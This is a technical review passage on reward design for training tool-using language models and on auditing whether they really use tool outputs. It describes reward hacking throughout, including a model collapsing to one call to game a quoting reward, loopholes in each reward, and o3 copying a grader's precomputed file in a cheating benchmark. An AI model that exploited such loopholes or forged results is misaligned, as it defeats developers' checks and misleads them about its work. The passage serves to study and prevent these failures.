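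An auditor can avoid penalising justified distrust by choosing questions that the model gets wrong from memory and returning a correct output. A model that reads the output critically should then change its answer, while one that ignores it would repeat its mistake. Figures from Yang and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. Six of their models averaged about 53% correct without a tool and 94.2% with unaltered search results, so they must have used the results on many questions they could not answer alone.

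## Rewards that tie credit to what the tool returned

An auditor can test whether a model uses tool outputs by altering them, but only after training. Several groups have tried to build a similar test into the reward, so that a model earns less for ignoring an output during training. The loosest of these rewards score whether the output was worth reading. Stricter ones check whether the output appears in the answer, test whether the model's assessment of the evidence changes when the evidence does, or rerun the attempt with a different tool call and compare the final scores.

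### Judging the returned image

*CodeV* trains a model that writes Python code to crop and enlarge parts of an image. The reward is

R = λ_acc r_acc + λ_tool r_tool,

where r_acc scores the answer, r_tool is the average score of the tool calls in the attempt, and λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each call. It sees the question and the returned crop but not the code or the reasoning, because the developers had found that judging those was brittle and expensive. The printed instructions award 1 point if the crop clearly shows at least one object that the question mentions, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match.

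Unlike a structural check, r_tool depends on the tool's output, but it doesn't depend on anything the model writes afterwards. The easiest way to earn the full tool score is therefore to crop the right object and then ignore the resulting image. A model that can't find the object still earns a quarter of the tool score for cropping something else.

It is unclear whether the judge would reject very large crops, because the printed instructions leave out the rule against them. In one of the developers' examples of unfaithful tool use, the model's last crop covered 73% of the picture.

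To measure the effect of training, the developers counted the questions that a model answered correctly after making at least one crop that showed the object. GPT-4o judged the crops. The table gives this count as a share of each test set.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 68.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% |
| DeepEyes | 49.7% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 34.1% | 20.1% | 7.6% |
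| Thyme | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

CodeV and DeepEyes both answered 84.8% of the V* questions correctly, but about 80% of CodeV's correct answers came with a crop of the object the question asked about, compared with 59% of DeepEyes's. On HR-Bench 8K, fewer than 20% of CodeV's correct answers came with such a crop.

This measure of faithfulness is close to the reward, since both use a judge to check whether the crop contains the object. It shows that the model learned to crop the right region, but not that it learned to use what the crop shows. The developers therefore also replaced every crop on V* with a masked image, noise, a random crop or nothing. CodeV's reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for DeepEyes. Its final answer changed in only 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 5% to 6% for DeepEyes. The developers explain that CodeV often switched to another line of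 reasoning, such as answering without the tool, and still reached the same answer.

Zhao and colleagues later found that CodeV usually denied seeing the object even in a crop centred on it. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can reword its reasoning and still reach the same verdict. This reward can't discourage false denials, because the judge never reads what the model writes about the crop. It also doesn't discourage cropping again, because a second good crop leaves the average at 1. The habit may come from the worked examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Some of these contain a second round of tool use, and a model could learn from them to reject its first crop without learning when to.

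The tool score still seems to have been useful. When the same starting model was trained on accuracy alone, it drifted towards reasoning only in text and averaged 51.2% on reasoning tests and 67.5% on perception tests. With the full reward, it averaged 54.2% and 69.7%. Training with a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano, gave results in between.

### Paying for quoted results

Sun and Kazakov tried to reward the link between the graph's output and the answer directly. They kept half of the reward for varied commands and changed the rest:

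R = ¼ r_ans + ½ r_type + ¼ r_quote.

r_ans is the answer score, made slightly more lenient for long answers, and r_type rewards the number of different commands. The new term is

r_quote = (number of productive calls) / (number of calls).

A call is productive if at least one entity it returned appears word for word in the answer. The software can compute r_quote without access to the right answer.

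Training started from the most stable model that the diversity reward had produced. Over the next 250 steps, the correct-via-tool rate rose at every test, from 3.77% to 4.84%, 6.37%, 7.28%, 8.16% and 9.57%. The model made 3.00 calls per question throughout.

The rise is less impressive than it looks, because training now rewarded almost exactly what the rate measures. Right answers that contained a returned entity rose by 205, from 133 to 338, but right answers overall rose by only 41. Those that the classifier attributed to memory fell by 164. The model may have begun to read the graph on those questions. It may also have learned to look up facts likely to contain an answer it already had from memory, which r_quote rewards equally.

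Within the next 50 steps, exact match fell from 39.5% to 0 and the model went from three calls per question to one. Sun and Kazakov hypothesize that it had found an easier way to satisfy r_quote by making any call, copying an entity from the result and stopping.

Because r_quote is the fraction of calls that are productive, it can reward stopping early. Suppose a question takes three lookups, and only the last one returns the answer. A model that makes all three has one productive call, so r_quote = 1/3. If it instead stops after the first lookup and copies an entity from it, its only call is productive and r_quote = 1. With a weight of ¼, stopping early adds 0.17 to the reward. The answer score averaged 0.41 before the collapse, so losing every right answer lowered the reward by only about 0.10. A large enough drop in the reward for variety would cancel the gain, but the model apparently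 kept a good part of that reward, since r_type still averaged about 0.51 at step 300, with one call per question.

Two figures don't fit the simplest version of this account, in which the model answers with a single copied entity. r_quote averaged about 0.51 at step 300, so only about half of the attempts can have quoted an entity successfully. And 12.1% of the answers (about 430) contained the reference answer, but none matched it exactly. Some of these should have been exact matches if the model had been writing a single copied entity, so many answers probably contained several entities or other extra text.

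The collapse happened in all four runs, each with a different random seed. Accuracy peaked at step 200 or 250 and reached zero by step 300. The model did not recover, and by step 400 even the two reward terms it had exploited were only about 0.09. The text of its tool calls also became more uniform, with entropy falling from 0.35 to 0.21 nats per token between steps 200 and 400. The rest of its text was already almost fully predictable.

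With clearer error messages, the collapse came even earlier, by step 150 in both runs. The fix that worked was to set r_quote to zero unless the model had made at least two different calls that returned something. In the three runs with this rule, the model kept making three calls per question until the runs ended at steps 300, 350 and 400.

This is good evidence that the one-call maximum caused the collapse, but weaker evidence that the new rule prevents it for good. The original runs took more than 200 steps to collapse, and the shortest repaired run lasted only slightly longer. The new rule also has a loophole, because a model can make two lookups and copy one entity from each into its answer, which gives 2/2 = 1. Multiplying r_quote by the answer score would remove the reward for copying wrong entities, but a model that answered from memory and looked up its own answer would still earn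 r_quote.

### Citing evidence and swapping it

Proof-of-Use, the method of Ma and colleagues, makes a search agent declare what it relied on and then tests the declaration. The declaration is the yes-or-no verdict and the citations that open each reasoning step, and every passage that a tool returns has an identifier for the agent to cite. If the format is valid, the reward is

R = (R_cite + R_swap + R_answer) / 3,

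and otherwise it is −1.

R_cite is a structural check, averaged over steps. A step scores 1 if its verdict and citations parse and agree with each other and every cited identifier exists, and −1 otherwise. An agent that always writes "no" and cites nothing gets the maximum score, as does one that always writes "yes" and cites the first passage.

R_swap tests one step per attempt, chosen at random from the steps with valid citations. q is the probability that the agent gives to "yes" after the real results, and q′ is the probability it gives after the software has changed those results.

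- If the agent wrote "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, and R_swap = q − q′.
- If the agent wrote "no", the software replaces one passage with an invented one that looks relevant, and R_swap = q′ − q.

If the agent's confidence that a passage helped falls from 90% to 20% when unrelated text replaces the passage, R_swap is 0.7. An agent that writes "no" regardless of the text gets 0. The test takes little compute because the software can reuse stored computations for the earlier text and process only the changed ending.

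R_answer combines two scores from judging models:

R_answer = α S + (1 − α) C.

S measures how well the cited passages support the answer, and C measures whether the answer is correct. The weight α changes during training:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(τ − c̄))).

Here c̄ is a running average of C, τ is a threshold, and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. With invented values of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.95 when the agent gets 20% of questions right and 0.05 when it gets 80% right. The agent first learns to give supported answers, which is easier, and later to give correct ones.

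This schedule has weaknesses both early and late in training. Early on, as with the quoting reward, a wrong answer copied from a cited passage earns almost as much as a right one. If the agent settled on copying, c̄ would stay low, α would stay high, and the reward would continue to favour copying. Late in training, S makes up only α/3 of the total, or less than 2% in the example. Little in the reward then ties the answer to the evidence, because R_cite and R_swap score only citations and verdicts.

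The table compares four behaviours on a question that the agent answers correctly, with α = 0.5. It assumes that S is 0 when the agent cites nothing.

| Behaviour | R_cite | R_swap | S | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passages and answers from them | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cites relevant passages, answers from memory, and the passages agree | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cites relevant passages, answers from memory, and the passages don't contain the answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
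| Always writes "no" and answers from memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Proof-of-Use therefore penalises an agent that never looks at its results, but not one that recognises a relevant passage, cites it and answers from memory, as long as the passage supports the answer.

If a model's verdict changes with the evidence, the model has read enough to tell relevant text from irrelevant text, but its answer may still not depend on the evidence. The probability of a "yes" verdict can differ between the real and altered results while the probability of each answer stays the same. Something similar happened in CodeV's perturbation test, where the reasoning usually changed with the crop but the answer rarely did.

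The replacement text also limits the test, because an agent can recognise unrelated text by its topic without checking any facts. For a "no" verdict, the agent earns more if it becomes more willing to accept an invented passage that may be false, so rightly distrusting the passage would lower its reward. A stricter test would use a replacement passage on the same topic that states a different fact, and measure the probability of the final answer. Because the altered text never enters the training update, R_swap can only reinforce attempts in which the verdict happened to be sensitive, and can't directly teach the agent how to respond to bad evidence.

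The table shows the percentage of answers that a judging model marked correct for the finished agent and the retrained DeepResearcher. The middle column gives results for an agent that was trained to imitate the worked examples for Proof-of-Use but had no reinforcement learning.

| Questions | Retrained DeepResearcher | Worked examples only | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
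| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The average lead over DeepResearcher is 7.2 points by this measure, but only 4.6 points by word overlap with the reference answer. Since a judging model also scored correctness during training, some of the 7.2-point lead may come from phrasing that such models score highly.

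Imitation alone doesn't explain the results. But isolating the effect of the new rewards would require comparing against an agent that started from the same worked examples and was then rewarded only for format and answers.

The agent's score also fell less than DeepResearcher's when the same irrelevant tool was added. On the same biomedical questions, it dropped only from 45.6 to 43.9. We would expect this from an agent that has learned to write "no" and try something else.

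Ma and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the reward at a time, and the results most strongly favor the answer-support score. Without S, training became very unstable and often collapsed. With a fixed average of S and C instead of the changing weight, the agent improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Testing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and the final result better. This shows that more swapping helped the score. Ma and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the swap test teaches the agent to rely on evidence, but they did not measure how often the finished agent's answers changed when its evidence did.

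### Comparing a call with an alternative

Another approach is to reward a call for improving the answer. *TACO* compares the answer's score before and after the call. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a call earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for spoiling a right one and 0 if the score stays the same. If the model has already answered correctly, a call whose result it doesn't use therefore earns nothing. Used alone, this reward is easy to exploit, because the model can state a wrong answer first, make a call and then give the right answer from memory.

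*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool call with a different action rather than with an earlier answer. Its method is PCCC-RL, called CVT-RL in an earlier version of the paper. The agent can search, read a passage in full, verify a claim against a passage, or finish with an answer and a list of supporting passages. The final score Y is 1 only if the answer is right and the list is complete.

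To measure what one decision contributed, the software does the following:

1. It restores the tools to their state just before the decision.
2. It runs the action that the agent chose, and a frozen copy of the agent finishes the attempt, which gives a score Y⁺.
3. It restores the same state again, runs an alternative action and lets the same frozen copy finish, which gives Y⁻.
4. It records the difference, D = Y⁺ − Y⁻.

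Suppose the question is where the founder of a museum was born, and the agent has already found the founder's name. In one branch, it searches for the birthplace and answers correctly with complete evidence, so Y⁺ = 1. In the other, it searches for the museum's opening date and never finds the birthplace, so Y⁻ = 0 and D = 1. If the agent had recovered and succeeded in the second branch too, D would be 0.

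The software picks the alternative using only what came before the decision. If the alternative also depended on the chosen action, a bad action could be compared with an even worse alternative and look good. An alternative that depends only on the history adds nothing to the training update on average, so it reduces noise without changing what the agent learns to maximise.

Replaying every decision would be expensive. A predictor therefore gives each decision a provisional credit d, and the software replays it with probability p. The credit used in training is

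credit = d + (S / p)(D − d),

where S is 1 if the software replayed the decision and 0 if it did not. Suppose that d = 0.2 and p = ¼, and that D is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the true credit is 0.5. Without a replay, the decision gets 0.2. With one, it gets 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 or 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.6. The average over all cases is ¾ × 0.2 + ⅛ × 3.4 − ⅛ × 0.6 = 0.5, which is correct even though the prediction was wrong.

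The drawback is that the credit estimate is noisy. Its standard deviation in this example is 1.13, more than twice the true credit. The method replays a decision more often when the prediction is uncertain, when an error would affect the update more, and when the replay takes little compute.

In an artificial environment where Meng and colleagues could calculate the true credits, the predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116, and the replays reduced it to 0.067. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of questions that require several linked facts. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly with complete evidence, averaged over eight runs.

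| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replays | 51.8 | 31.0 | 50.4 |
| Replays, used to fit a step score | 52.5 | 33.0 | 50.4 |
| C3, another replay method | 55.8 | 35.9 | 52.4 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

PCCC-RL beat the method with the same access to replays by about 4 points on the first two sets. It led C3, which also runs alternative continuations, by less than 1 point on those sets and trailed it slightly on the third. The benefit of PCCC-RL appears only over many updates. When Meng and colleagues gave it and a comparison method the same replay data for a single training update, they found no clear difference.

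At an equal number of generated tokens, PCCC-RL took 15% more processor time than training without replays. For the same amount of ordinary training, it took about twice the computation. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on MuSiQue, both C3 and replaying decisions uniformly at random did better than PCCC-RL at the largest computing budget. The method also depends on accurate checking. When they corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the MuSiQue score fell to 30.2%. The software must also be able to restore the tools exactly, which is possible with a fixed collection of documents but not with the live web or with actions that can't be undone.

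Unlike changing the output of the same call, replaying a different action changes the call's text as well as its result, so D includes any help that the model gets from writing the call itself. Still, the method removes one cause of decorative calls, which is equal credit for every call in a successful attempt. A call whose result makes no difference earns about the same as an alternative that also makes no difference, so its average credit is zero, which is neither a reward nor a penalty.

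The list of supporting passages makes cheating harder, because the agent can learn the passages' identifiers only from its tools. But it can still search properly, list the right passages and take the answer from memory.

Meng and colleagues tested for this by editing the evidence after training. When the edit kept the meaning, the agent kept its answer in 92.2% of cases. When the edit changed or deleted the fact that mattered, the agent responded correctly in 69.4% of cases, compared with 63.8% for the method with the same replay access. Because training didn't use these edits, the result is better evidence that the agent uses what the tools return than a score it has learned to maximise. The agent was weakest on scope. For example, when told that not all of six sensors had passed a test, it concluded that some had, although it's possible that none had.

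### Swapping the output and scoring the answer

A reward could combine the swap from Proof-of-Use with the replay from PCCC-RL. The software would keep the call, return the real output *o* in one branch and an unrelated output *o*′ in the other, let a frozen copy of the model finish both, and pay

D = Y(*o*) − Y(*o*′).

This applies the subtraction behind Visual Evidence Gain to the final score. A decorative call would earn zero on average, because both branches would end the same way and any benefit from writing the call would cancel out.

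Even this reward could not identify every model that answers from memory. A model could give its remembered answer when the output looks relevant and decline to answer when it doesn't. It would then be right with the real output and fail with the unrelated one, so D would be 1, as it would for a careful reader. Training might not push a model towards this behaviour, since the update would change only the text of the real branch, but a model that already behaved this way would get the full reward. Replacing the output with a false passage on the same topic would expose it, but rewarding the model for following false passages would teach it to be gullible. The safer way to distinguish such a model from a careful reader is to train on questions that the model can't answer from memory, where recognising a relevant passage earns nothing unless the model also reads it.

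## Changing the training questions, the starting model and the weight of step rewards

Keeping a model training on questions that require a tool is hard because, as the model improves, it can answer some of them without the tool. Zhao and colleagues blame questions that don't need the tool for decorative cropping, so they choose the training questions again at every step. Other repairs change the model that training starts from, or limit when step rewards count.

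### Questions that need the tool

Each question in the method of Zhao and colleagues comes with a crop that shows the evidence for the answer. Before training on a question, the software has the current model answer it several times from the whole image alone, and several times from the whole image plus the correct crop. The model can't call tools in either condition. The software keeps the question only if

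accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole image alone ≥ δ,

where δ is a positive threshold. During training the model gets only the whole image and has to find the right region itself. Supplying the crop for the check matters because a model that aims its crops badly would otherwise make every question look as if zooming were useless.

Suppose a question asks for the colour of a distant cyclist's helmet. The model answers eight times under each condition, and δ is 0.3. These numbers are invented.

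| Stage of training | Right from the whole image | Right with the correct crop | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.625 | Keep |
| Middle | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.375 | Keep |
| Late | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.125 | Drop |

A list made before training would still include this question at the end, when the model could usually earn the full reward without looking at a crop. The rule also drops questions that are still too hard. If the model gets no attempts right from the whole image and one right with the crop, the gain is again only 0.125.

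In the main training run, between 17.9% and 27.9% of the questions passed at each step, so the software checked more than four questions for each one it kept.

*ToolVision* (2026) measures the tool's benefit in a similar way, but only before reinforcement learning begins. A right answer with working tool calls earns a bonus of 0.5 on questions where the tool clearly helped the starting model, 0.2 where the evidence was weaker, and nothing on other questions. If the model later learns to answer one of the 0.5 questions without the tool, it still earns the bonus for a call it no longer needs.

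Zhao and colleagues also reward direct answers. A model that crops every time gets little practice at answering from the whole image, so its measured accuracy without cropping may be lower than it could be with practice. The rule would then keep questions that don't need the tool. The model makes 12 attempts at each question. If at least six are right, including at least three without calling the tool, each right answer without a call earns an extra 0.2 on top of the usual 0.9. At the middle stage of the example, the model might get eight attempts right, three of them without a call. Those three would earn 1.1 each and the other five 0.9 each. If only two of the eight were direct, all eight would earn 0.9.

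The full method raised accuracy on V* from 78.5% to 90.1%. In the test that returns crops with and without the target, the model was right 94.5% of the time about whether the target was there, compared with 70.8% for Pixel Reasoner, the best of the three earlier models. But the V* results don't show what the selection contributed, because a version without the selection or the direct-answer reward also scored 90.1%. The versions' scores differ more on HR-Bench 8K, which has larger images.

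| Version | Attempts with a call, late in training | HR-Bench 8K | Target recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% | 77.3% | 94.5% |
| No reward for direct answers | 99.4% | 74.8% | 92.6% |
| No selection | Below 1% | 71.5% | Not reported |
| Neither | 98.3% | 71.9% | 91.9% |

Rewarding direct answers is harmful unless the training questions are selected. On unselected questions, the reward led the model to avoid the tool by step 24 and reduced accuracy on large images. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) describes a similar decline in tool use by a model that had learned to call tools from worked examples. Many of its training images were simple, so the model soon learned to answer directly, which was more efficient. Its accuracy still rose from about 0.60 to 0.70, so a falling call rate is a problem only if the remaining questions require a closer look at the image.

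In 7.5% of the questions, the software had blurred or covered the evidence, and the right response was that the answer could not be determined. Zhao and colleagues made the same edits to irrelevant parts of other images so that the model would not treat every edited image as a sign of an unanswerable question. Leaving out the unanswerable questions reduced target recognition by only 3 points, but accuracy on HaloQuest, a test designed to provoke false claims about images, fell from 70.7% to 31.7%. Selection without the direct-answer reward scored 56.7% on HaloQuest, below the 62.0% of the version with neither selection nor that reward, so selection alone does not reliably prevent false claims.

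The main drawback is that every question needs known evidence. Zhao and colleagues generated 13,000 questions about objects that a separate model had located, most of them no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. For a search agent, the evidence would be a passage that contains the answer. The rule also leaves equal credit in place. At the middle stage of the example, the model answers correctly half the time from the whole image, so an attempt that ignores its crop can still earn the full answer reward.

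*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to a wider set of tools, including text recognition and chart reading. It rewards only the outcome and adjusts the questions as the model's perception improves.

### Tasks whose later steps need earlier outputs

Developers can also make a tool necessary by building tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, built chains of two to seven such steps to measure how often agents cheat. In one three-step chain, the agent does the following:

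1. It finds the period in a service log when something went wrong.
2. It extracts the identifiers of certain requests from that period.
3. It looks up each identifier in a set of data files and collects the matching records.

The grader recomputes the results. It checks that the identifiers fall inside the period from step 1, and that step 3 supplies a correct record for every identifier from step 2. It also compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, so an invented file fails even if its format is right. The model can't answer from memory because the software generates new data for each task.

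The benchmark measures how often an agent exploits a weakness in the task or its grading, which is not the same as ignoring a tool's output. In one logged run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed identifiers that belonged to the grader and copied them, so it did use a tool output, but the wrong one. Sequence manipulation, in which the agent skips a step or forges its result, is the category closest to a structural shortcut and made up 31% of the exploits.

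Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 and found exploit rates ranging from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate rose with the length of the chain, most sharply at five steps. Thaman attributes this jump to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent can't check itself. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the pattern is much more reliable across models than for any one of them.

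Thaman used the tasks only for evaluation, but their design would suit training because software can generate unlimited new versions and grade them automatically. The grader also recomputes the final result, whereas the chemistry reward of Dariani and colleagues left the last tool output unprotected.

A developer would first have to close the loopholes, because training reinforces whatever passes. Thaman's hardened version moves the grader out of the agent's reach, removes its files from the workspace, adds checks on each step, and gives each task a random value that later files must repeat. These changes reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed at about 83%. Even at 0.8%, about 6% of groups of eight attempts would contain an exploit. The random value is also a weak test of reading, because a model can copy it forward and ignore the rest of the file. Training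 should use separate tasks of the same kind, or the benchmark will stop being a fair test.

Long chains also produce few successes to learn from. If a model completes each step 60% of the time, it completes a five-step chain about 8% of the time, and more than half of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. Starting with two-step chains would avoid much of this problem.

### Holding the model close to its starting point

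Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the current model and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)) over text *y* that the current model writes. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of this tether.

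Suppose the starting model puts its tool call in the right place 95% of the time, but the current model does so only 50% of the time. For that one choice,

KL = 0.5 log(0.50 / 0.95) + 0.5 log(0.50 / 0.05) = 0.83.

The penalty is 0.04 if β = 0.05 and 0.21 if β = 0.25.

Sun and Kazakov made this fivefold increase after their reward for varied commands had led the model to write calls that the software couldn't parse. With the stronger tether, training remained stable past step 400, and the model reached 38.4% exact match with three calls per question. But when they compared tether strengths (β) of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25 under the same reward, the results did not improve steadily as β increased. Sun and Kazakov suggest that the tether interacts with how little a model learns from a malformed call. Developers should therefore try several values.

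This experiment tested whether the tether kept the format from decaying, but not whether it prevented the one-call shortcut. A tether preserves the starting model's habits, so it helps only if those habits are worth keeping. It also can't make up for a reward that favours the wrong call. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slide presentations with β = 0 and a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. After 1,000 training steps, the agent called the same reviewing tool on all 35 turns of its test and produced no slides. That tool always reported success, much like the graph command that never returned an empty list. The paper attributes the collapse to both the missing tether and the bonus. Zhao and colleagues also trained without a tether and saw no such collapse, but they trained for only 40 steps.

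### Teaching the model to use tools first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces, so several groups first train the model to imitate good examples, which can come from the model itself. Sun and Kazakov ran their tethered model on 27,639 training items and kept the 14,082 attempts (50.9%) that had a valid format and an exact-match answer containing at least one returned entity. They trained the original Qwen model to imitate these attempts and then applied the reward for varied commands again.

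The resulting model reached 40.0% exact match, and its accuracy was about 12 points higher with tools than without them. Four runs with different random seeds averaged 40.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points, making this one of the best-replicated results in the study. But the improvement over the alternatives is small, as simply continuing to train the tethered model gave 39.4%. Self-distillation had a clearer effect on the correct-via-tool rate, which was 5.81% compared with 4.59%.

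The filter may also have been looser than its description. Only 3.77% of the tethered model's attempts on the test questions were right answers that contained a returned entity, yet 50.9% of its attempts on the training questions supposedly met that condition and also had a valid format. The model had already trained on those questions, which would help it answer them correctly, but this hardly explains why its answers would contain the graph's entities so much more often, and the study doesn't explain the difference. If the filter in practice only required a call that returned something, many of the examples would have shown decorative calls. Anyone who copies this method should test a sample of the filtered attempts by altering their tool outputs.

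The same procedure failed on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model had stopped calling the graph by step 100, while its exact match rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Llama had learned from Qwen's attempts instead of its own and started from a version without instruction training, so it's unclear which difference mattered. *ParaVT* (2026) found a similar contrast between two Qwen models that answer questions about videos. Over 520 training steps, Qwen2.5-VL never called a tool, while Qwen3-VL still made calls in 14.4% of its attempts.

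Zhao and colleagues show that 1,000 examples can be enough, compared with the 333,000 used for CodeV. Their examples show how to answer directly, zoom in before answering, recover from a crop that missed the object, and search several regions before concluding that the question has no answer. To decide which questions to pair with a direct answer, they asked the untrained model each question four times. Questions it got right at least three times became direct-answer examples, and those it got right at most once became zooming examples.

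A model that imitates a whole recovery example also learns to crop the wrong area. The developers therefore left the text of the failed request out of the training update but kept it in the context, so the model learns to write that the object isn't in the crop and to look elsewhere. Without the worked examples, target recognition was only 51.9%.

### Step scores that can only subtract

*Lean4AgenticRL* trains agents to repair software and work at a command line. An attempt's outcome score, α, is 1 if it passes the tests and −1 if it fails. The training software also divides each attempt into stages, such as reproducing a bug or writing a fix, and gives each stage a score β (unrelated to the tether's coefficient) of 1 if it meets its goal and −1 if it doesn't. A third score, γ, applies the penalties for repeated and empty commands. It is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules and 0 otherwise.

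The rules penalise these steps:

- running the same command three times in a row
- running a command that does nothing or only waits
- printing fixed text
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step with no action before the end
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed

The stage score counts for 0.5 in an attempt that passes and 0.2 in one that fails. A step that breaks a rule gets −1, or its ordinary score if that is lower.

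| Attempt | Stage goal | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Passes | Not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The developers tested the penalties in 30-step training runs with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the model solved 44.0% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. It solved 49.4% after training without the penalties and 56.0% after training with them. The number of repeated commands rose by 66.8% when the model was trained without the penalties, but such commands almost disappeared when it was trained with them.

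The table also shows two gaps in the penalties. First, breaking a rule brings no extra penalty in a failed attempt whose stage goal is not met. Second, the table applies only when none of the attempts in a group pass or at least 75% do. In every other group, each step gets only the outcome score, so a pointless repeat in a successful attempt is rewarded like any other step. The penalties still worked well, perhaps because habits learned in one kind of group carry over to others.

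The larger gap is that all six rules check only the form of tool calls, so an agent that opens a new file at every step and ignores what it reads breaks none of them. The rules can remove the crudest decorative calls, but an auditor would still have to alter tool outputs to find the rest.

### Step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits step scores more strictly. It applies them only when every attempt in a group is wrong, and otherwise scores attempts on their answers alone.

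In such a group, a separate model scores each step of reasoning. The software adds up the scores from each step to the end of the attempt,

c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S,

where r_j is the score of step j and S is the number of steps. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. A step therefore gets credit for the quality of what follows it as well as its own.

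Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems. The table shows the average of their scores on six tests.

| Training signal | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |
| VeriGate's step scores without the gate | 21.7% | Not reported |
| One combined step score per attempt | 10.0% | 40.9% |

On the smaller model, step scores did harm when they replaced the answer reward but helped when they only filled in for it. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative improvements. Over half of the 12% comes from a 30-problem competition test, where solving one more problem raised the score from 6.67% to 10%.

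None of these experiments involved tools, and tool calls would raise two difficulties. The first is that the gate may be open most of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this is 6% when p = 0.3 and 43% when p = 0.1. The knowledge-graph model began with almost no right answers, so the gate would have been open for nearly every early group.

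The other difficulty is that adding up scores favours long attempts. Suppose one failed attempt has three steps and another has six, and every step scores 0.5. The first step of the short attempt has a sum of 1.5, which is the group's mean, so its advantage is 0. The first step of the long attempt has a sum of 3 and an advantage of 1.84, although every step has the same score. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all the sums in a group equally has no effect, but an extra call raises only the sums of the steps before it. If each well-formed call earned a point, a model could gain credit by adding calls. Averaging the later scores instead of summing them would remove this incentive.

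### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

| What the audit finds | Repair to try | What to watch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer most training questions without the tool | Select questions again throughout training | Accuracy with and without the correct evidence |
| The model skips steps or invents their results | Chained tasks with recomputed results | Forged results that still pass |
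| Calls stop parsing as training goes on | A stronger tether, tested at several strengths | Calls written compared with calls that ran |
| The model ignores outputs, or never calls, from the start | Worked examples, including some with useless outputs | Responses to altered outputs |
| Calls repeat or do nothing | Penalties that can't add to the reward | Slightly reworded repeats |
| The model earns step rewards while its answers get worse | Step scores only when every attempt fails | How often that happens |

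The best first step is to alter the starting model's tool outputs and check whether its answers change, which takes little computation and no training. If the model already ignores the outputs, training on worked examples should come before any change to the reward. The results of Zhao and colleagues support this order, because good training questions did not fix a model that had never been shown how to respond to a bad crop.

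Next, the developer can run the selection rule once on the existing training questions. If few pass, most of the questions can be answered without the tool, and no tether or penalty will change that. The developer should add a reward for direct answers only after selecting the questions, because the model may otherwise stop using the tool.

If the model can't answer the questions without the tool, has seen good examples and still ignores what the tool returns, the remaining option is a reward that depends on the tool's output, as in the replay or swap methods. These methods take more computation than the other fixes and have loopholes of their own, so they make more sense after those fixes have failed.
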